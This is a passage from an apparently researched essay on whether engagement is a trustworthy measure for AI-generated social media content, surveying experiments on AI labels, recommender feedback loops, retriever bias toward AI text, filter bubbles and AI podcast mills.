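*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled test of engagement against quality for generative AI. In the study, 680 Americans talked in groups of five on a purpose-built discussion site, spending ten minutes each on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had one tool based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, a button that suggested conversation starters, feedback on draft comments, or ready-made replies that agreed,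 disagreed or stayed neutral.

The tools increased activity by the usual measures. All four made comments longer, and the chat assistant raised the average from about 19 words to 29. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly across the group and made a comment more likely to get a reply. People who had the chat assistant or the suggested replies said such AI would make them more willing to join online discussions.

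Participants were less pleased as readers, rating other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality in the groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters. They also rated the replies they received lower in every AI group except the one with suggested replies, where ratings were slightly higher. Dislikes rose with all four tools, and a dashboard that counts every reaction as engagement would show this as an improvement.

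Participants were also more suspicious of each other in the AI groups, where they thought 38% to 44% of the others were using AI, compared with about 14% in the groups without it. Møller and colleagues also found that conversation got worse further down a thread once AI had entered it, so some of a tool's harm can fall on people who never used it.

These results may not apply directly to AI-generated feeds. Most people used the tools to help them write, and in the chat groups only 13% to 16% of final comments overlapped directly with the assistant's text. The discussions were short, participants were paid, and no recommender chose what they saw. Still, the experiment shows that making writing easier can increase how much people write and lower readers' opinion of it within half an hour.

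AI-written text can also bring in more viewers on a live platform. CUHK Business School's *While AI whispers, content creators make magic* describes an experiment on an Asian short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. Nearly 40% of the platform's videos had no title, so its recommender had little information about them. In July 2023 the platform gave randomly chosen creators a tool that wrote titles from the video's frames. Videos with AI-written titles got 1.6% more views and 0.9% more watch time on average.

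The average combines very different results for videos with and without a human title. When AI replaced a human title, views fell by 37.9% and watch time by 32.6%. Some of that drop may reflect which videos creators chose to use the tool on, and a view records only that someone started watching. Creators who edited the AI's suggestions did better than those who used them unchanged. The gains therefore came mainly from videos that would otherwise have had no title. This fits the case for using AI to make things that nobody else was going to make, but it doesn't support replacing what people have already made.

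Google has used AI to rewrite headlines in Discover, the personalised list of articles in its phone app. Some of the new headlines misstated the articles. Google nevertheless kept the feature in January 2026, telling The Verge that it "performs well for user satisfaction". Google did not say how it measured satisfaction. It may have used a survey, clicks or something else, so this case doesn't prove that Google kept the feature because of clicks.

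A user metric can be good even when headlines are false. For example, a headline might say that a council has banned dogs from the park when the article says the council rejected the ban. Someone who reads only the headline may feel well informed and say so in a survey, even after a week of reflection. Surveys can detect the regret that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because people are aware of it, but finding an error that the reader hasn't noticed requires someone to compare the headline with the article.

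### What changes when people know it is AI

Labeling a post "AI-generated" changes only what viewers know about it. If engagement falls when the label is added, some of the earlier engagement depended on viewers not knowing that AI made the post.

*AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen's account from Copenhagen Business School, describes two online experiments by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer. Almost 700 people saw posts with identical content labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. For posts meant to stir feelings, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points. For informative posts, the drop was about 27 points. The "AI-enhanced" label reduced engagement by roughly half as much in each case.

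Effects in a live feed look much smaller. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports the difference as 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall. The gap between the two studies may exist partly because participants in an experiment read the label, while Wessel says that many platforms make theirs easy to overlook.

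In a later version of the TikTok study, Carney and the same co-authors ran eight more experiments to find out why engagement fell. The label weakened viewers' sense of a bond with the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Viewers weren't worried about quality and had no general dislike of AI. Disclosures that signalled more effort could reduce the drop. On this account, people like a video partly to thank someone for their effort, so some likes on an unlabelled AI-generated clip may rest on a mistaken belief that someone made that effort.

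Other results are kinder to AI content:

- Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, summarises an experiment in which 479 people on a Chinese survey site judged a screenshot of a TikTok product video. A headline saying that AI had made it raised their intention to engage and lowered their opinion of its quality.
- Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, studied a large video platform. Plays and likes for AI videos fell after it introduced a disclosure policy, but labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones. These findings are preliminary, and creators who disclose may simply make better videos.
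- *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok.
- *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), reviewing earlier research, cites a study in which labels did not significantly change the engagement that people reported.

These studies compare different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A field comparison of labelled and unlabelled AI videos also picks up differences between the people who made them, whereas an experiment can use the same video with and without a label. The content matters too, since a product clip may gain from the novelty of AI, while a personal moment no longer has a real person behind it. The screenshot experiment is the biggest problem for using engagement as the deciding signal. Its engagement result favours AI, but the same label moved interest and perceived quality in opposite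 directions.

Whether people's reactions should count for more when they know about the AI depends on what the post implies. A defender of engagement could call the drop a prejudice, like that of a diner who enjoys a wine until he sees the price. This is a fair point about a cartoon cat, since nobody thought the cat was real. But the influencer's sunset post implies that somebody stood on that beach, so a viewer who learns otherwise has found out something about what the post was offering.

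*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no label on 58% of the AI content it examined on TikTok in its first round, and on 41% in its second. Engagement figures from such a feed come largely from people who haven't been told that the content is AI-generated. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, cites research in which users generally valued labels and wanted them on all AI-generated content. It also warns that lower engagement could discourage disclosure. A company that judged labels by engagement alone might therefore drop them even though its users want them.

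### What people mean by slop

Public complaints about AI slop are also stated preferences, and they are more specific than the word "slop" suggests. From their Reddit sample, Li and Banks derive the definition "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". That is, the content itself has faults, platforms help it spread, and people disagree about it. The faults include merged bodies, misspelt signs, invented facts and plots that break their own rules. Many users also objected to cruelty, especially towards animals, which can appear in clips without any of these faults. Some defended well-made AI content, saying it wasn't slop.

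One Reddit user had kept track of a wood man, a coffee girl and a troll man across several videos, and joked that the "AI slop cinematic universe is getting crowded". This person may be a fan, since remembering the characters takes some attention. Another user complained that the videos' logic had ruined their attention span, which sounds more like someone who keeps watching without valuing the videos. Both would have produced much the same watch history, so a recommender that relies on it would treat both as fans.

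People who had chosen to use an AI video app responded more warmly. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) read 254 comments on 41 videos on Sora for *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*. Many commenters praised the ideas and the realism, and several asked for the prompt so they could try it themselves. Some briefly forgot that they were watching AI-generated video. Others suspected that fellow commenters were bots, and if they were right, the comment counts measured something other than people's interest.

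Sora's commenters are as unrepresentative as the Reddit critics, but in the opposite direction. People in both groups still judged AI-generated video clip by clip, praising one for a good idea or objecting to one that showed a kitten being tortured. A company that uses total watch time for AI-generated video to decide how much to supply doesn't separate the clips people liked from the ones they objected to.

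### Why surveys can mislead too

People may give survey answers that they think sound respectable. Someone who enjoyed six episodes of a cat soap opera may call it a waste of time because that seems the intelligent thing to say. Partly for this reason, economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not predict behaviour.

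A fairly small bias of this kind would reverse the result for the two invented formats. People watch Format A for 20 minutes a day, so it matches B's 9.6 worthwhile minutes if 48% of that time is worthwhile. Viewers said 40%, but if embarrassment lowered their answers by ten percentage points, the true share is 50%. A then provides 10 worthwhile minutes, and the format with more watch time is the better one. Embarrassment is also likely to be strongest for the silly, low-quality formats that AI produces in bulk, so a survey could understate the value of AI slop in particular. Asking people to look back over a longer period, as Altman's six-month test would, allows time for regret to appear, but it doesn't remove this bias and it adds memory errors.

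People's considered preferences are not always nobler than their impulsive ones, either. Milli and colleagues took about twenty posts per person, re-ranked them by whether that person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. On reflection, people had asked to hear less from their opponents. However, each feed was drawn from only about twenty posts, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to include.

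Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that considered judgement is what a person really wants, so the model can't show which answer to trust. Someone who thinks they ought to prefer documentaries may be wrong about themselves, and a platform that showed them mostly documentaries would be serving the person they would like to be.

Some behaviour is less exposed to either problem. When people follow an account, they make a deliberate choice about future posts, which commits them to more than an answer on a form does. In the study of X by Epstein and colleagues, the accounts people followed and the posts they reposted fitted their stated values, but their replies did not. Embarrassment and impulse are both less likely explanations when behaviour and stated values agree. Time spent watching a clip that a recommender chose offers no such check, and it may be most of the evidence a company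 has on a feed of generated video from strangers.

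## Do recommendation loops amplify AI content and narrow what people see?

People can click only on clips they have seen, so engagement data depend partly on what the recommender showed them. A recommender that learns from these data therefore learns partly from its own past recommendations. This can turn a small advantage into a large one, or create a large advantage where none existed.

### A feed as an urn

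A feed might draw on two sources, A and B, and show each in proportion to its past clicks plus one. Both start with half the views. If A gets the first click, its share rises to two thirds until the next click. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a jar from which someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

Suppose users like A and B equally and click on 10% of what they see from either. After 100 clicks, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely. Each new click matters less than the one before, so the shares settle down, but they can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on early luck. In one run out of five, one source ends up with more than 90% of the feed. If the feed had shown both equally often, each would have had between 40 and 60 of the first 100 clicks about 96% of the time. A manager who saw only the click totals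 from the urn could easily conclude that users preferred the source with more clicks.

If users click on A 11% of the time and on B 10% of the time, A eventually fills the whole feed, but very slowly. B's count grows roughly as the 10/11th power of A's, so A needs about 30 billion times as many clicks to go from half of the feed to 90%. Until then, luck still matters a good deal. B is ahead in about 30% of runs after 10,000 clicks and in about 22% after a million.

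If the feed instead counts only yesterday's clicks and has a large audience, the ratio of A's share to B's grows by a factor of 1.1 every day, and A goes from half of the feed to 90% in 23 days. The users and the clips are the same as in the feed with a longer memory, so a one-point advantage in clicks is little help in predicting how far AI-generated clips will spread.

AI-generated clips can also fill most of the feed because more sources produce them. If nine of the ten sources in the urn are AI generators and users like all ten equally, AI-generated clips get 90% of the feed on average.

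One of the features that weaken the loop in real feeds is exploration, which means showing some items regardless of their record so far, to learn how people respond to them. If our feed gives 10% of its places to a source picked at random, A levels off at about 68% of the feed, despite its higher click rate. When A and B are equally good, the random places slowly erase the effect of early luck.

New clips help limit the recommendation loop because they start without any clicks, and most older clips go stale within days. This effect is weaker if the ranking model scores new clips by their similarity to old ones, as Meta's can on Instagram, because a popular style can then keep its advantage after its earlier clips have gone stale. People also get bored, so the tenth clip of the same kind in an evening may get fewer clicks than the first.

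A platform can also rank sources by clicks per view instead of total clicks. About 15,000 views of each source are enough to tell an 11% click rate from a 10% one fairly reliably. This removes most of the luck from the ranking, but if the feed then always shows the source with the better rate, A takes over the feed much sooner.

### Simulated feeds

Researchers were simulating such loops long before AI-generated clips became common in feeds. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated users who had a true preference for each item but knew it only imperfectly. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, describes the rest of the design, in which each user picks one item from a recommended list, giving more attention to the top, and the recommender retrains on those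 picks. Chaney and her co-authors compared the results with a scenario in which everyone received the recommendations that best matched their tastes.

The loop made users' behaviour more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they liked the recommendations. Most people worry about a different kind of narrowing, the filter bubble, in which users drift apart.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguish two effects that people often confuse. They use "echo chamber" for a change in the user, whose interest in something grows or shrinks with repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" for a change in what the system selects. Either effect can occur without the other, so a person's interests can become extreme even if the feed stays varied. They model interest as a quantity that changes a little each time the person sees an item, and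 call the system degenerate when interest moves to an extreme.

Real shopping data also show some narrowing. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that people who followed a shopping site's recommendations tended towards an echo chamber in what they clicked, but less so in what they bought. Buying costs money, so this fits the suspicion that clicks make people's tastes look narrower than they are.

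The newest general treatment is by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. They apply control theory, the mathematics that engineers use for thermostats and autopilots. In their simplest example, each user has a position between 0 and 1 on some topic, and each recommended item has a stance on the same scale:

new position = (1 − α) × old position + α × stance of the item

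Here α is how strongly one item moves the user's stance. The system shows an item with stance 1 to anyone whose stance is above 0.5 and an item with stance 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 are at 0.98 and 0.02 after 30 items.

De Pasquale and colleagues then replaced some of the system's recommendations with random ones. In simulations of 100 people over 30 steps, more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement, so a platform that judges the change by engagement alone would reject it.

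The reliability of this trade-off depends on the measure of engagement, which is the user's position multiplied by the item's stance. This product is zero for any item with stance 0, even when the user wants exactly that stance. De Pasquale and colleagues also point out that people sometimes engage with things that enrage them, which the model leaves out. They expect a more sophisticated system to lose less engagement than a random one, by finding items that introduce a new viewpoint but suit the user in other ways.

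*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) describes a live experiment on a large video recommender, which found that showing people less potentially objectionable content could raise their engagement by up to 2%. This suggests that reducing such content doesn't always conflict with increasing engagement. The recommender was designed to maximise engagement, but its predictions had apparently been keeping engagement lower than it could have been.

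De Pasquale and colleagues also describe a feedback loop caused by users leaving. They imagine a platform with 495 users from one group, who each have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and 505 from another, who each have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and newcomers tend to resemble the people already there, so the first group shrinks to a small minority. People who dislike AI-generated clips could disappear from a platform's data in the same way. As they left, average engagement with AI clips would rise even though nobody liked the clips more than before.

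Creators can leave too. In another example, two groups of 100 users each like a mainstream creator, and a group of ten likes a niche one. If the system gives everyone their favourite, the niche creator gets only 10 of 210 views, too few to keep that creator on the platform. The ten fans are left with the mainstream creator, and the value they get falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Every recommendation is the best available at the time, so testing the feed on any single day would not reveal the problem.

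### Do ranking models favour AI-written text?

The urn model gives neither source an advantage until somebody clicks. A real ranking model might rank AI-generated items higher from the start. If it gives A 10% more views than A's clicks warrant, the effect is the same as if users clicked on A 10% more often.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, found that search models favored AI-written text and called this source bias. They had a language model rewrite about 5,000 scientific abstracts and 110,000 Wikipedia passages, so that each human text had an AI-written version with the same meaning. In a sample of 100 pairs, human judges almost always found the two versions equally relevant to a search query. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, but they didn't know which version was AI-written.

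Neural retrievers, which match the meaning of a query and not just its words, tended to rank the AI version higher. One, ANCE, ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for about 15% of queries and an AI-written one first for about 25%. Dai and colleagues report this as a relative gap of 47%, which is the difference divided by the average. Across four retrievers and both collections, the relative gap for first place ranged from 7% to 52% in favour of AI. It was larger, at 42% to 67%, for models that reorder an initial list of results.

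The gap shrinks to between 2% and 21% when measured over the top five results, so someone who reads down the page will often find both versions. Older keyword-matching methods mostly favoured the human text, perhaps because people also write the queries, but *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes that preference as varying.

Several of the same researchers then moved from search to recommendation. In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System Feedback Loop*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite Amazon product descriptions. They tested four recommendation models, each with two ways of reading text, on three categories of products: health, beauty and sports. In 21 of the 24 combinations, the AI-written description ranked above the human one for the same product. The gap in the top five ranged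 from 5% in favour of the human text to 41% in favour of the AI text.

They also had simulated users click on the rankings and retrained the models on those clicks. The preference for AI descriptions grew from round to round until it levelled off, and it appeared even where a model had started with a slight preference for human text. In one test on health products, models without any correction reached gaps of 109% to 122%, meaning the AI versions scored roughly three and a half to four times as high as the originals. The models' accuracy also fell by between 3 and 16 points on a 100-point scale over 20 rounds.

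This is the most direct evidence that a loop can amplify AI content, but the simulation's assumptions favour amplification. In the main version, users look only at the top item, and they never notice that a text is AI-written or tire of its style. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they simulated clicking in three other ways. They could also largely remove the bias, usually with little loss of accuracy, by penalising a model whenever it scored an original and its rewrite differently.

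*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) confirmed the original search results but linked the preference for AI text to how the models were trained. All of the original models had trained on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries in which people have marked the passages that answer them. Models trained without such labels showed no general preference for AI text. Before training on MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever favoured the human versions by about 20% on the abstracts and 18% on the Wikipedia passages. Afterwards, it favoured the AI versions by 26% and 23%.

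*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, although some of the gaps could have been due to chance. Results for the other eight were mixed, and one strongly favoured human text on most datasets.

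Huang and colleagues trace the models' preference for AI text to the relevance labels used in training. Passages that people marked as relevant tend to read more smoothly and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. AI-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a model that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will score AI text higher too. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because its link with the models' scores was weak, and Xion and Nejdl found that a related measure predicted relevance hardly better than chance.

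Feed-ranking models can learn from clicks as search models learn from relevance labels. If people click slightly more often on smoothly written titles, a ranking model could learn to favour smooth writing in general, including AI-written titles that nobody likes any better. This is an extrapolation from search. Xion and Nejdl cite similar preferences for AI-generated images and videos, but also in search models rather than feeds that rank by engagement. To measure amplification on a live platform, researchers would need to know the AI-generated share of both what people post and what they see, and companies seldom publish either.

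### The filter bubble debate

Researchers have tested narrowing on live platforms much more thoroughly, though mostly in politics. The internet activist Eli Pariser started the debate with his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He had noticed that his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He argued that personalisation was giving each person a private world of information, and that people neither chose what went into it nor saw what it left out.

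Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* argues that terms like "filter bubble" are too poorly defined to test, and recommends studying each stage of the loop between people and machines separately. Pariser's filter bubble idea contains at least two claims, that recommenders narrow what people see and that the narrower selection changes what they think, and the evidence for each is different.

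The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta and more than 40,000 consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, but their views on issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge did not change measurably on either platform.

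In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election. Those changes made the usual feed temporarily cleaner, so it was a poor stand-in for Facebook in an ordinary year.

YouTube's recommender appears to steer people towards more moderate content. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, programmed bots to copy real people's viewing histories. Some bots then kept watching what the person had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan content. If a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the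 recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced recommendations or slanted ones meant to create filter bubbles. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views. The co-authors include Chaney, who had simulated the loop in 2017, and Guess. The researchers argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that algorithms polarise people, but they acknowledge that experiments of this kind can't detect small or slow effects.

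Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find that reordering people's feeds changed how they felt about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. That is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have shifted in three years.

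### How the results fit together

The Facebook experiment supports a mild version of Pariser's first claim, since ranking showed people less from moderate friends and mixed sources. But the chronological feed drew on the same friends and pages. If most of a person's bubble comes from the accounts they chose to follow, switching off the ranking leaves most of it in place. The YouTube study also points to people's own choices, which were more partisan than the recommendations.

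The second claim holds up better for feelings than for opinions about policy, which people form over years and from many sources. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of content, whereas switching Facebook to a chronological feed changed several things at once. Users saw less incivility but more politics, for example, and some of these changes may have cancelled out. The result on X also fits the Twitter audit, in which engagement-based ranking favoured angry and hostile posts. On this reading, ranking by engagement does political harm more by showing people too much anger at the other side than by hiding the other side from them.

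A more recent experiment suggests why switching off a feed may reveal little about the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched users of X between ranked and chronological feeds for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the ranked feed shifted some of their political views in a conservative direction, but moving them off it had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

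### When the feed can make the item

All these experiments studied choices among existing items, which limits what we can infer from them about a feed that generates a video for one viewer.

YouTube's recommender may steer heavy partisans toward more moderate videos partly because it learns from what similar viewers watched, and most popular videos are not very partisan. A video generated for one person has no other viewers, so the system has to rely more on that person's own history, as in the simple model by De Pasquale and colleagues. A generator can also keep making videos on the same topic, so someone who has watched every existing video about a secret city under Denver would not have to move on to something else.

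AI-generated content could also broaden a feed. De Pasquale and colleagues want recommenders to find items that introduce a new viewpoint in a form the user already likes. Often no such item exists, but a generator could make one. Whether this broadens the feed would depend on what the company rewards. In their model, a company that rewarded only engagement would have little reason to add variety.

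The research methods would also be harder to apply if the platform made a new video for each viewer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could send a bot to watch the same videos as a real person because those videos had stable addresses, but here the bot would get different videos. A chronological feed would also be a poor comparison, because a video made on request has no natural place in it. Researchers would have to compare generators, or the instructions given to them, and would need the company's help.

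### An AI agent that tunes the recommender

Engineers have always been part of the loop too, because they adjust how much weight or space each part of the system gets. Meta has begun to give some of this work to a language model. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adjusts live recommenders on two large, unnamed social platforms.

On a video service, the agent controls how many candidates each retrieval source (one of several methods for finding videos a user might like) can contribute. Every three days, it checks how often each source's videos lead to engaged views, reviews its last three rounds of decisions, and shifts candidate slots from weak sources to strong ones. A separate program keeps the total within a fixed limit. A/B tests then measure the effect, and the results go into the agent's memory for the next round.

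The agent's first proposal slightly raised watch time. Its second shifted budgets too far and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, it reached a setting that raised video sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost. Susan Li told investors that a new ranking model had produced about the same gain in Instagram sessions. On the other platform, the agent saved millions of dollars a year in computing capacity without a significant change in engagement. Azhar and colleagues say that running the language model costs tens of dollars per deployment and reduces several weeks of an engineer's work to a few days.

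Shifting budget towards sources that have done well is much like adding balls to the urn, although limits on each change prevent one source from getting the whole budget. For now, the agent adjusts budgets but not the ranking logic. Azhar and colleagues would like to extend it to ranking, and they expect automated safeguards to gradually replace human supervision as confidence in the agent grows. They do not discuss AI-generated content.

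Meta chooses the agent's goal, which for the video service was engagement. The published template of the agent's instructions includes figures on engagement and cost, but no survey answers or measure of variety. Meta could add these, but the agent's memory covers only about nine days, and an answer to Altman's question about the past six months would arrive roughly 60 cycles after the decision it concerned.

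## How suppliers and bots inflate engagement

When a recommender rewards engagement, whether an engineer or an AI agent tunes it, content suppliers have a reason to raise engagement in the easiest way they can find. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had held for years tended to break down once governments tried to use them to guide policy.

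With AI-generated content, the law covers three separate problems:

- **Content fitted to the metric.** Real people watch, but the supplier has raised clicks or watch time with tricks that do nothing for them, such as a misleading title.
- **Fake engagement.** Bots or hired clickers produce the numbers, so they reveal nothing about what viewers like.
- **Lucky results.** A supplier publishes many items, keeps the ones that did best and mistakes their luck for appeal. Nobody has to cheat.

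A platform that caught every bot would still have misleading titles, and an honest supplier can still mistake luck for popularity. Suppose a company publishes 3,000 podcast episodes in a week, each on a different topic, and each topic attracts 15 listeners on average. By chance, about 375 episodes will get 20 or more. If the company then makes a second episode on each of those topics, only about 47 will reach 20 again. The company can therefore identify most of the lucky topics by counting only the second episode's listeners.

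### Clickbait and quality in the same video

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality to put into it and how much gaming, meaning tricks that raise engagement but make the item worse for the viewer. In a simple version of the model:

engagement = quality + gaming

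value to the viewer = α + quality − gaming ÷ t

cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming

Here α is the value of an item that nobody put any effort into, t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and γ is the effort tricks take relative to quality. γ is always below 1, so raising engagement takes less effort with tricks than with quality. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item that is worth at least zero to them, where zero is the value of whatever else they could be doing. A creator earns 1 when their item is shown.

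Because viewers can leave, a creator who keeps adding tricks to game engagement eventually has to add quality too. Immorlica and her co-authors prove that in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, items with more gaming have at least as much quality as items with less. This result requires all viewers to be equally tolerant of gaming, and gaming to take some effort or money. It would help explain why carefully made videos often have lurid thumbnails.

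Their result on viewers' welfare bears more directly on whether engagement should be the deciding signal. Suppose there are two creators, gaming takes no effort, and α and t are both 1. If the platform recommends items at random, creators make no effort and viewers get a value of 1. If it ranks by engagement, creators add gaming until viewers are barely willing to stay. Every item is then worth nothing to viewers, even if its creator put effort into quality. For example, an item with a quality of 0.5 and gaming of 1.5 has an engagement of 2 and is worth 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Ranking by quality would give viewers about 1.67 on average, but a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

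Engagement ranking leaves viewers worse off than random recommendations if all viewers are equally tolerant of tricks and get some value from items made without effort. If they get no value from such items, they get no value under either method. In a version of the model based on watch time, with two types of viewer, engagement ranking can leave viewers better off than random recommendations when the two types have fairly similar tolerances, and worse off when their tolerances are far apart.

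Ranking by engagement can reduce engagement. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with many groups of viewers whose tolerances differ widely. Each creator aims at one small group and invests little in quality, so total engagement is lower than if the platform had ranked by quality. This can't happen when all viewers are alike.

The model does not mention AI, but a generator can be treated as a change in the effort creators need. If it makes tricks easier, the average quality of what people watch surprisingly rises in the model, because creators waste less effort on gaming. That needn't help viewers, who got nothing in the example above even though gaming took no effort. The model also fixes the number of creators and allows each only one item, so it can't represent a supplier who publishes thousands.

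A more serious limitation is that viewers in the model know what an item is worth before they watch it, while clickbait works largely because real viewers don't. The evidence from real posts is also thin. Immorlica and colleagues found in survey data on Twitter posts that angrier posts tended to get more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. They treated anger as a sign of gaming and likes as a sign of quality, but likes are themselves engagement, so the same pattern would appear if anger simply attracted likes.

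### When twenty listeners are enough

An item pays for itself once its expected revenue exceeds its cost:

break-even audience = cost per item ÷ revenue per listener

If each listener brings in five cents, an episode that costs $500 to make needs 10,000 listeners to break even. One that costs $1 needs 20, and one that costs five cents needs a single listener. Lower costs therefore make it profitable to serve audiences that no studio would have considered. The best argument for AI-generated content is that it can serve such audiences, for example with a cartoon for forty families, but the same low costs can also make a show profitable when its only audience is twenty people who opened it by mistake.

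The best-known example is Inception Point AI, a podcast company with eight employees. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* reports that each episode cost $1 and needed only 20 listeners to profit from programmatic ads, which software sells and places automatically. Bloomberg's *Startup CEO Vows to Keep Mass Publishing AI Podcasts* (2025) gives the threshold as 20 impressions rather than 20 listeners. If 20 listeners hear three ads each, advertisers would have to pay about $17 per thousand impressions to cover the $1 cost. With only 20 impressions, they would have to pay $50 per thousand, which seems high for programmatic ads.

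Both versions come from the company, and its other figures suggest that the $1 cost per episode left out many expenses. TheWrap reports 12 million lifetime downloads. In Podcast Business Journal's interview *Jeanine Wright*, the chief executive said the company had made more than 160,000 episodes. That is roughly 75 downloads each, well above the 20 needed to recover $1 at five cents a download. At that rate, the downloads would have brought in $600,000 over about two years, against $160,000 in production costs. The remaining $440,000 would not cover eight people's salaries for long.

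In 2025 the company had 4,749 AI-generated shows on the podcast host Spreaker, according to Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows*. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's network had only 300 active shows and had stopped trying to make money from them. Wright said that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention", though she denied that the catalogue itself was a stunt. The cost and break-even claims are well documented, but the company's history gives little reason to think that the business was profitable.

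Wright's interview also shows how a supplier can fit content to a metric without deceiving anyone. Her company titled a show about whales "Whales" because people search for that word. When the activist Charlie Kirk was shot, it published a show about him within an hour, and by her account its shows soon took three of the top five places in searches for his name on Apple and Spotify. The downloads show that people wanted to know about Kirk, but they are much weaker evidence that people wanted an AI-generated show, or would have chosen it an hour later with more to choose from.

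Production costs have kept falling, but if nobody will pay to reach the audience, no audience is large enough to cover even a small cost. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) describes an engineer in New York who publishes more than 2,000 AI-generated podcasts a day at an apparent cost of five cents, though it is unclear whether that covers each podcast or the whole day's output. His network claimed 158,208 downloads in 30 days. If he kept up that pace all month, each new podcast got fewer than three downloads on average. No podcast host that sells advertising would take him, so he was asking for donations.

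### AI images on Facebook

Facebook had an early version of this industry. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 71,000 followers. One unlabelled image of a kitchen got 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, which put it among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

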